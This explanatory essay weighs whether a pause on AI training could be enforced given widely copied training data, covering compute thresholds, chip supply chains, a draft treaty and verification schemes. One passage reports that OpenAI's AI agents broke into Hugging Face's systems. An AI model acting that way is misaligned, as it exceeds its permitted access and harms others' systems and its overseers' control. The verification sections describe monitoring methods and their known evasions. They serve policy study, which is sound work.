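# Can a pause on AI development be enforced when the training data is already collected?

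## What a pause would forbid and what AI is built from

A pause on AI development is a voluntary or legally required halt to training AI models more capable than those that already exist. People could keep using existing models. Public calls for some kind of halt have drawn tens of thousands of signatures, but a common objection is that they come too late. Developers train AI on text, computer code and other material collected from the web and elsewhere, and companies, universities and private individuals in many countries now hold copies of it. Whether a pause could still be enforced depends on what developers need besides data and on what exactly the pause would forbid.

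### Compute, data and algorithms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) attributes AI progress mainly to compute, data and algorithms. Data is the material a model learns from, such as a recipe page or an encyclopedia entry. Compute is the calculating work and the chips that do it. Algorithms are the methods. A better training algorithm saves compute, much as long division reaches the same answer as repeated subtraction in far fewer steps.

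Training is the computation that turns data into a working model. For a language model, the computer runs a piece of text such as "preheat the" through the model, compares the model's prediction with the word that came next ("oven"), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and some chips can run the model. Running a finished model, for instance to reword a letter, is called inference. Inference does not require the original training data, so even recalling all of that data would not switch off any existing model.

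The unit for all this work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Because chips vary, analysts compare clusters in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second at a standard level of precision.

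A real model gives a sense of scale. *Olmo 3* is a family of language models whose makers disclosed nearly everything about them. The larger one has 32 billion weights, and *Olmo 3* (2025) records that its main training stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per weight per token:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP

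That figure is just above the limit in the most detailed draft treaty for a pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Their two limits are compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a rule forbids training or requires monitoring.

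The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the roughly 40 per cent of full speed that the Olmo 3 team achieved, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore helps enforce the limit on training, because anyone cheating with a small cluster would have to train for years.

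Proposals for a pause differ on how much computation a training run may use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that set a threshold for prohibition, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about seven hours and a run of 10²⁷ takes nearly ten months. The lowest threshold would rule out training many models that already exist, while the highest would leave developers a good deal of room.

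Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that FLOP thresholds have no technical basis and that regulators should look at data as well. In one of their examples, a model with 170 million weights scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while a model with 3 billion scored 73.4. The smaller model is a specialist, though, so the example is stronger evidence against using thresholds to prevent narrow dangers than against using them in a pause on general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues concede that they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and compute is a stand-in that inspectors can measure in advance.

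### Who pauses, and what they stop

The smallest kind of pause is one a company imposes on itself. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI first halted inference inside its research clusters for frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at a task, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes a company statement that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a standing rule the company also adopted, which requires staff to stop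 a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm.

A national law would bind every developer within one country. So far, governments have used compute thresholds mostly to select models for extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. A law that banned training in one country would still leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Scher and colleagues guess that a halt in the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

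The third kind is an international agreement. Under one draft, the United States and China lead a coalition, each with a veto over its technical body, and inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run between the draft's two thresholds. An international agreement is the hardest of the three kinds to bring about, but most of the argument over enforcement concerns it because it is the only one that reaches rivals abroad.

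A pause could forbid different things, most simply training above a compute threshold. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that predate it. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those models, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

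A pause could also forbid research that improves AI. Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same number of FLOP, so models could still improve under a cap on compute alone. The draft therefore bans some research and limits monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list. The ban could instead cover chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production and export controls on chipmaking equipment among existing proposals. A halt to chipmaking would act slowly on its own, because about 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist.

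Advocates of a halt do take data into account, though none of these targets is the stock of data itself. Scher argues that a durable halt would have to address all three inputs, since advances in one can make up for limits on another. The draft's controls on methods would cover new ways of selecting or generating data, and developers would have to show inspectors the training data for every run above 10²² FLOP. These measures apply to what developers do with data from now on and do not require anyone to find and destroy old copies.

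### What "enforceable" means

A pause should count as enforceable if it has a rule clear enough that one can tell when somebody has broken it, a fair chance of detecting a breach, and a response that matters to the party that committed it. Speed limits are enforceable in this sense because they have posted numbers, cameras and fines, even though drivers still speed.

A compute threshold is harder to define clearly than it may seem. Experts disagree about whether it should cover only a model's initial training or also later training and even inference, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could also exploit the unit of measurement, since chips can work with longer or shorter numbers. The draft treaty prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

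Violations are detected through verification, which Scher defines broadly as whatever makes one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping to the rules. Most of the technical literature is about verification, and much less of it covers how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis stops once someone has detected one. Scher and colleagues go a little further, listing diplomacy and economic sanctions first and then unspecified means to disrupt a forbidden project. Penalties may also deter people before anyone is caught. Scher guesses informally that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

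By this standard, OpenAI's pause was real but not enforceable, because the company wrote the rule, had its own staff watch for breaches, and could resume when it chose.

### The data already collected and who holds it

The largest public stock of training data is a copy of much of the open web, which the nonprofit Common Crawl has been collecting since 2008 and gives away. The archive exceeds 10 petabytes, or ten million gigabytes. The October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes uncompressed by Common Crawl's count. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, a paper from January 2026, estimates the whole archive at more than 100 trillion tokens and notes that it lacks pages behind a login, including much of social media. A Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions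 of the archive.

Copies of Common Crawl's archive are easy to find. Amazon hosts it for free download, and Common Crawl says academic cloud platforms around the world also store its data. Purdue University's research computing centre lists the text of the January 2026 crawl among its datasets (Purdue RCAC, 2026). The text takes up 6.5 terabytes and was downloaded on 7 March.

Other groups then clean the raw pages and publish the result. Google published a dataset called C4, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published RefinedWeb. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reduced 96 crawls to 15 trillion tokens, nearly three times what the larger Olmo 3 model used in its main training stage. At 44 terabytes, it would fit on a few large hard drives. The dataset has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining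 via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Hugging Face also released its cleaning code, so anyone with the crawls can recreate the dataset.

Collections of code and books are smaller. One public code dataset holds 783 gigabytes in 86 programming languages. Harvard's library has released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes. That text comes to about 242 billion tokens, little more than one per cent of FineWeb. Developers and data vendors also hold unpublished collections.

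The clearest evidence of what goes into a general language model comes from developers that disclose their training data. In the main training mix for Olmo 3, web pages supplied 76.1 per cent of the tokens, scientific and other academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, and code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, 6.9 per cent. Most of the rest was mathematics, and Wikipedia made up 0.04 per cent. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mix of web text, code and mathematics totalling 10.6 trillion tokens, with some of the code material generated artificially. The leading commercial developers disclose far less, and their mixes may well differ, but nothing suggests that they have found a substitute for text and code.

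The companies that run chatbots hold most chatbot conversations, though researchers have published samples. The Olmo 3 team used one sample, WildChat-1M, as an example of good text when building the filter that graded its web pages. A modest number of conversations can thus influence which of several billion documents a model learns from.

When people say that "they already have our data", they often mean personal records rather than the data used to train general AI models. These records include the profiles that social media platforms and advertising companies keep, the files that data brokers compile from purchases and public records, and perhaps the answers in survey archives. They mostly show who people are, what they buy and what they think, and are used mainly to predict or persuade them, for example by estimating how a group will vote or choosing which advertisement to show. A table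 of shopping habits does little to teach a general model to write software. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the platforms also hold enormous amounts of private writing. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, observe that whether companies may train on such material could affect how much data they have for larger models.

Profiles can also be useful without any training. Gupta and colleagues stress that a finished model can take in new information during use. A campaign could paste a voter's profile into an existing chatbot and ask for a letter likely to win that voter over. This is inference, so a pause on training would not cover it.

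## The case that dispersed data makes a pause unenforceable

Some critics of a pause think it would be unenforceable because so many copies of the training data are already in circulation. The strongest version of their argument is as follows.

1. What a developer needs in order to build AI, mainly data and methods, is information.
2. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost and without leaving a trace.
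3. Nobody can therefore prove that every copy is gone. An inspector can watch a company wipe a disk, but cannot show that there is no second disk.
4. A developer that secretly keeps training while the others stop will gain on them, so a pause that cannot detect cheating rewards it.
5. A pause therefore binds only those honest enough to keep it.

In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen contrasted AI with plutonium, which is hard to come by, and called AI "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code".

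### Why data resists control

Hausenloy and colleagues want to regulate data, but they also give the fullest account of what makes it hard to control. They list the properties of data that hinder regulation before proposing measures such as planting traceable strings of characters in dangerous documents.

Data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. A thousand laboratories can train on the same Common Crawl archive at once, but a chip training one laboratory's model is unavailable to the rest.

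It is also hard to restrict access to data once it is online. Putting a newspaper's articles behind a paywall today does not affect the copies that crawlers made last year.

Data is easy to copy, and each copy is identical to the original. At 250 megabytes per second, a typical hard drive speed, copying the entire FineWeb dataset takes about two days. Hausenloy and colleagues write that tracking every copy is nearly impossible once data has leaked.

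Data is also easy to hide because it needs so little equipment. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, nearly twice the size of FineWeb. The engineers had packed all the drives together on an earlier trip, but this time they spread them over four suitcases to avoid making customs officers suspicious. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which US export rules kept out of China, and later flew home with a few hundred gigabytes of results, including a model's weights. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, but that Malaysian law does not treat such servers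 as controlled goods, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Finally, developers can increasingly synthesise data, for example by having an existing model write programming exercises and solve them. They can do this in private, so a regulator has no supplier or download to monitor. Hausenloy and colleagues judged in 2024 that synthetic data could not yet replace human-made data, but thought it might in the long run.

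### Why undetected cheating would pay

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* is the closest published statement of the whole argument. It responds to the spring 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt, and it considers a moratorium under US law. It argues that the government would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and would have no easy way even to list which ones should. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". The commentary contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are hard to get and have few other uses. AI requires data and computing power, "both of which are readily accessible". The argument depends on that claim being true of computing power.

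A little algebra shows why detection matters so much. Suppose that a country gains *G* if it trains in secret and succeeds, loses *L* if others catch it in time, and has a probability *p* of being caught. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

If *p* is zero, any gain is enough, but if *p* is 0.9, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss.

The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* extends this argument with game theory. Rivals can often keep an agreement without trusting each other, because whoever cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. The author argues that this deterrent fails if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI gains a permanent lead, since the others could never punish it. A country that pauses while its rival cheats risks permanent subordination, whereas one that cheats and gets caught risks sanctions or a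 military strike, which the author considers a smaller loss. The essay concludes that a country that wants to minimise its greatest possible regret should cheat.

The author claims that this holds even if inspectors can verify a pause, but the calculation assumes that nobody can rule out secret cheating, so it applies only where verification is poor. It also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that a rival is cheating the same weight as an even chance. One reader objected that a country which builds an AI it cannot control loses along with everyone else, and so has little to gain by cheating. The same reader pointed out that advanced chip factories and giant data centres are easy to check for. The author agreed that they are easier to check than software, but replied that the danger lies in what a model can do, and that better methods might produce the same capabilities with less compute.

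The security researcher Muhammad Amir makes a more moderate version of this case in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Amir thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for AI rules, with agreed thresholds and direct crisis lines. But he argues that AI has nothing like the rare materials and visible facilities that give nuclear inspectors leverage. Data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread across the world economy, and in his view a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of breaking it. He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

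Amir cites the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as evidence that capability spreads despite controls. SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter US restrictions. This shows that a determined state can work around export controls, though making chips for a phone is a long way from making AI chips by the million. Even some who would like the option of a pause accept part of the case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

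The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that nobody could force a large and powerful state to comply with a pause. This objection would hold even if detection were perfect. It has nothing to do with data and would apply equally to a treaty on chips.

### The precedent of encryption software

Governments have tried before to control information that people could copy. The best-documented case is the US attempt to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For much of the twentieth century, governments and armies had the best methods almost to themselves. In 1976, the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to exchange secret messages over an ordinary network.

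US law classed encryption products as munitions, so exporting them required a licence. By the early 1990s, officials usually refused a licence for software with keys longer than 40 bits (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a powerful computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

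The rule soon produced odd results. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department for permission to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department said the book could be exported freely but the disk needed a licence.

Philip Zimmermann had meanwhile written a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). After it appeared on the internet, where foreigners could download it, federal prosecutors opened an investigation in 1993. Zimmermann said other people had posted it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time, in *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*, that critics had argued the law was unenforceable because the technology already circulated worldwide.

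The controls also ran into trouble in court, though not decisively. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code counts as speech, and in 1997 that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 but then withdrew its decision to rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 the judge ruled that Bernstein had no standing to sue.

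By then strong encryption was on sale in much of the world. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a survey 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong methods, and the foreign products were on average as good as American ones. A group that lobbied against the controls paid for part of the survey, but the White House reached much the same practical conclusion and lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products in September 1999. Zimmermann had summed up the critics' case as "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy," which anticipates the argument against a pause.

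The controls did, however, slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, and delay was one of their purposes. Companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus often had to remove or weaken the encryption in the versions they sold abroad. Kehl and colleagues note that many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, which could leave American customers with the weak one too. The controls failed to stop determined individuals, but they changed what large companies shipped, and large companies are the ones that train frontier models. The economic cost of the controls also helped to end them. One 1998 study put the cost to the US economy at between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, and industry lobbied hard against them.

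The comparison between PGP and AI is weakest on the point that matters most here, which is what someone can do with a copy. Someone who copied PGP had a finished program that would run on a home computer, while someone who copies the FineWeb dataset still has to train a model on it. The nearest equivalent to PGP in AI is a published set of weights, which people would remain free to run during a pause.

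### What would have to be true

If the critics are right about copying, a pause cannot work by controlling data. It might still work by controlling another input that developers cannot do without. A regulator needs a firm hold on only one necessary input to stop training, so critics who say that nobody can stop it have to show that all of them are out of reach.

Data is necessary but far from sufficient for training current kinds of models, which also takes a lot of computation. Training a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 on one pass through FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 230 years to do this, and sixteen of them, the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, would need more than 14 years.

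The company had all its data in Beijing, but the chips it wanted were elsewhere. It spent months planning the trip to Malaysia, including more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, but it did get to use the chips. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using their chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, and the company registered one with three Malaysian citizens as directors.

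The critics' conclusion could still be true in either of two ways. The first is that data could be enough in practice, so that somebody with a good collection and a cluster too small to notice could build models stronger than today's. That depends on whether the data people already hold, plus what they can synthesise, is good enough, and on how far better methods can reduce the compute required.

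The remaining inputs may instead be as dispersed as data. This is largely true of methods, since researchers publish many of them and carry the rest in their heads. Brookings and Amir assert that it is also true of chips, but give little evidence. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, treats the chip supply chain as what a pause would have to control. Renting a server is easy, but a large training run takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Widespread things can also be tracked, as most cars are by their number plates. The open question is whether anyone could assemble enough chips for a forbidden training run, and keep them running for long enough, without being noticed.

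## The case that controlling chips is enough

Supporters of a pause can accept almost everything the critics say about data. In their view, a government that can deny developers the computing power needed to train models doesn't need to recall the data they have already collected.

### Three disks and 16,000 chips

The largest model that Meta released in 2024 illustrates how different the two inputs are, though the field has since advanced. It has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

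At about four bytes of plain text per token, the training set comes to about 62 terabytes, which fits on three 24-terabyte hard drives. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token gives the computation:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 running at about 40 per cent of full speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The training run takes about 69 days on 16,000 of these chips, three years on 1,000, and about 188 years on 16, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored.

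Sixteen chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the 16,000 chips would cost about $500 million and fill 2,000 eight-chip servers.

### What makes chips governable

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. The nineteen authors, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, do not call for a pause, and they regard controlling compute as only part of governing AI.

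Large clusters are detectable because they need so much space and power. A data centre for one can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and it needs permits. The 16,000 H100s in the example would draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put a cluster underground or inside a factory, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. They also point out that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing.

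Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. If a hacker breaks into a cluster, the owner can cut off access once they notice, but nobody can take back a published dataset.

Compute is also easy to quantify. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and data transfer rate to other chips. An inspector who knows what a cluster contains can work out the largest training run it could complete in a given time. Researchers' talent is much harder to measure, and Sastry and colleagues place data and algorithms in between.

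They rate compute "high" on all four counts and data "high" on none. These ratings are judgements, but they reflect clear physical differences. They rate a finished model as hard to detect, since one copy runs on relatively few chips and a thief can steal the weights. Inspectors enforcing a pause therefore have to stop a forbidden training run before it ends, because afterwards the model can be copied, as data can.

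### Where AI chips come from

AI chips depend on several products that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Chip factories use lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. It makes most AI chips with one generation of its manufacturing process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run.

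The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed it data quickly, and two or three companies dominate that market. Finally, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging method called CoWoS. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and a shortage of CoWoS capacity was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025.

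Memory and packaging may be the best places to monitor AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor output. A monitor in a packaging plant would therefore see little besides AI chips, while one in a fabrication plant would mostly see chips for other products, such as phones.

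The concentration may not last. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though much less efficiently, and China is building its own supply chain. Monitoring factories also doesn't cover chips already sold. Some people expect new chips to outnumber the old ones so quickly that the old ones can be ignored. Scher and colleagues disagree, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

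### From chips to a treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bases its pause on these properties. Its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped the 405-billion-weight model less than 3 per cent of the way through its run. The cap is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap to allow for better algorithms, and they call all their figures best guesses.

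The lower cap applies to any further training of a model that predates the agreement, so a developer could not take old weights and train them up to the higher limit. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medical technology.

Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each country would have to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task, so three eight-chip servers in different rooms of one building would have to be registered. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language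 guide, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the rule would affect almost no households.

**Consolidation.** Owners would have to keep registered clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can reach quickly, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain private property. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues see destroying today's chips as the only feasible alternative, because the chips are not secure enough for reliable remote monitoring.

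Monitors would track each new chip from the memory and processor factories to its installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The coalition would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside it. It could also cap yearly production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave.

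A member with credible information about a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. However, the coalition's Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil, though a refusal would look suspicious. The draft partly makes up for this serious weakness by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by offering whistleblowers protection and asylum.

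A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to treat the action as aggression. The same measures could be used against countries outside the coalition. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters.

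These threats might well deter a small country, but carrying out the last one against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say it is hard to predict how well it would stop secret state projects. They also don't think controlling chips alone is enough for very long, which is why the draft restricts research too.

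### How inspectors could check declared training

A register shows inspectors where the chips are but not what they are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out afterwards.

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and records the hash where the owner cannot edit it. The timing has to be random, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
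2. The owner keeps a log of every training run. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and the log of the run that they came from.
5. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of that run. They start from one saved copy of the model, feed it the logged data and check that the result comes close to the next saved copy. Small variations in the hardware make an exact match unlikely.
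6. If the log holds up, inspectors use it to work out the total FLOP and compare that with the limit.

Repeating only part of a run takes less computation than repeating all of it. Suppose an owner divides a run of 10²³ FLOP into 1,000 stretches and inspectors repeat ten of them. That takes 10²¹ FLOP, or less than two days on 16 H100s. Ten random checks would catch at least one fake about 89 per cent of the time if the owner had faked a fifth of the stretches, but only 1 per cent of the time if the owner had faked just one. Inspectors therefore need a good way of choosing which stretches to repeat.

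They also need to sample enough chips. Suppose that someone with 100,000 H100s spreads 10²⁴ FLOP of forbidden training over a year. Shavit cautiously assumes that the chips run at full speed, in which case the job needs only about 32 of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of chips will have at least one from the past month. The probability that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is then

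*q* = (32 ÷ 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.0003

If each inspected chip has a probability *q* of revealing the run, the probability that inspectors miss it after examining *n* chips is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, they need to examine about 7,600 chips over the year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy ten times as many chips, so they would need only about 770 inspections. These odds apply only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation.

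Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million fast chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the draft treaty's cap is a tenth of the run size Shavit considered, and about 20.2 million frontier AI chips now exist. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, the same formula gives about 1.5 million inspections a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, about 1,500 people could do this, still a small workforce for a treaty of this importance.

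Speed is a bigger problem than staffing. Shavit's calculation is for catching a run within 30 days of its end, but 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and the owner could then copy the weights anywhere. Sampling after the fact can deter a government that fears exposure but cannot stop one willing to be caught. The draft treaty would require continuous on-site monitoring, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot determine.

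### Which of these tools exist

Shavit presented the method as a design with open problems. Inspectors need to know which part of a chip's memory holds the weights. They also need to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until they can make that distinction, some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips sold before 2023 also lack the necessary security features.

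Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier version of the re-running check. Shavit's follow-up with Choi and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), added new tests. One relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so inspectors can tell whether a saved copy trained on the data in the log. In experiments, the tests caught every attack then known from the earlier research, but a government with a large budget could look for new ones.

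Reinforcement learning makes training runs harder to check. Shavit suggests recording a hash of the training data before a run begins, so that the owner cannot invent a log afterwards. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run by attempting tasks, so that data cannot be hashed beforehand. Shavit leaves this problem open.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table shows how mature some of the main mechanisms are.

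| Tool | What it could show | State of development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Usable now, if inspectors have access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Already collected | Ansari |
| Power metering | A large cluster is running | Usable now for rough detection | Ansari |
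| Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic | A job is AI training | 95 per cent accurate in tests, but not systematically tested against disguise | Ansari |
| Partial re-running | A training log is genuine | Research prototype | Choi and colleagues |
| Random snapshots of weights | Which training runs a chip took part in | Design only | Shavit |
| Tamper-resistant FLOP counters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development | Ansari |

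The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. A pause that began next year could not rely on such metering.

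Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the technical tools need years of work, but they argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras straight away. To show that nobody had used the chips for a forbidden run, the owner would then account for each chip's working time until the unexplained hours were too few for such a run.

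Such accounts would have to be very complete. On H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so the forbidden run would use 0.8 per cent of them. Software that recognises training 95 per cent of the time could not rule that out by itself. The owner could also split the run among several sites. Physical access is most convincing when inspectors can confirm that chips are off or cannot take part in large-scale training.

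### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Companies treat their weights, data and training methods as trade secrets, and armed forces will not want a rival's inspectors near their computers. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding every developer's compute reports would attract spies, and that employees who moved to a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them.

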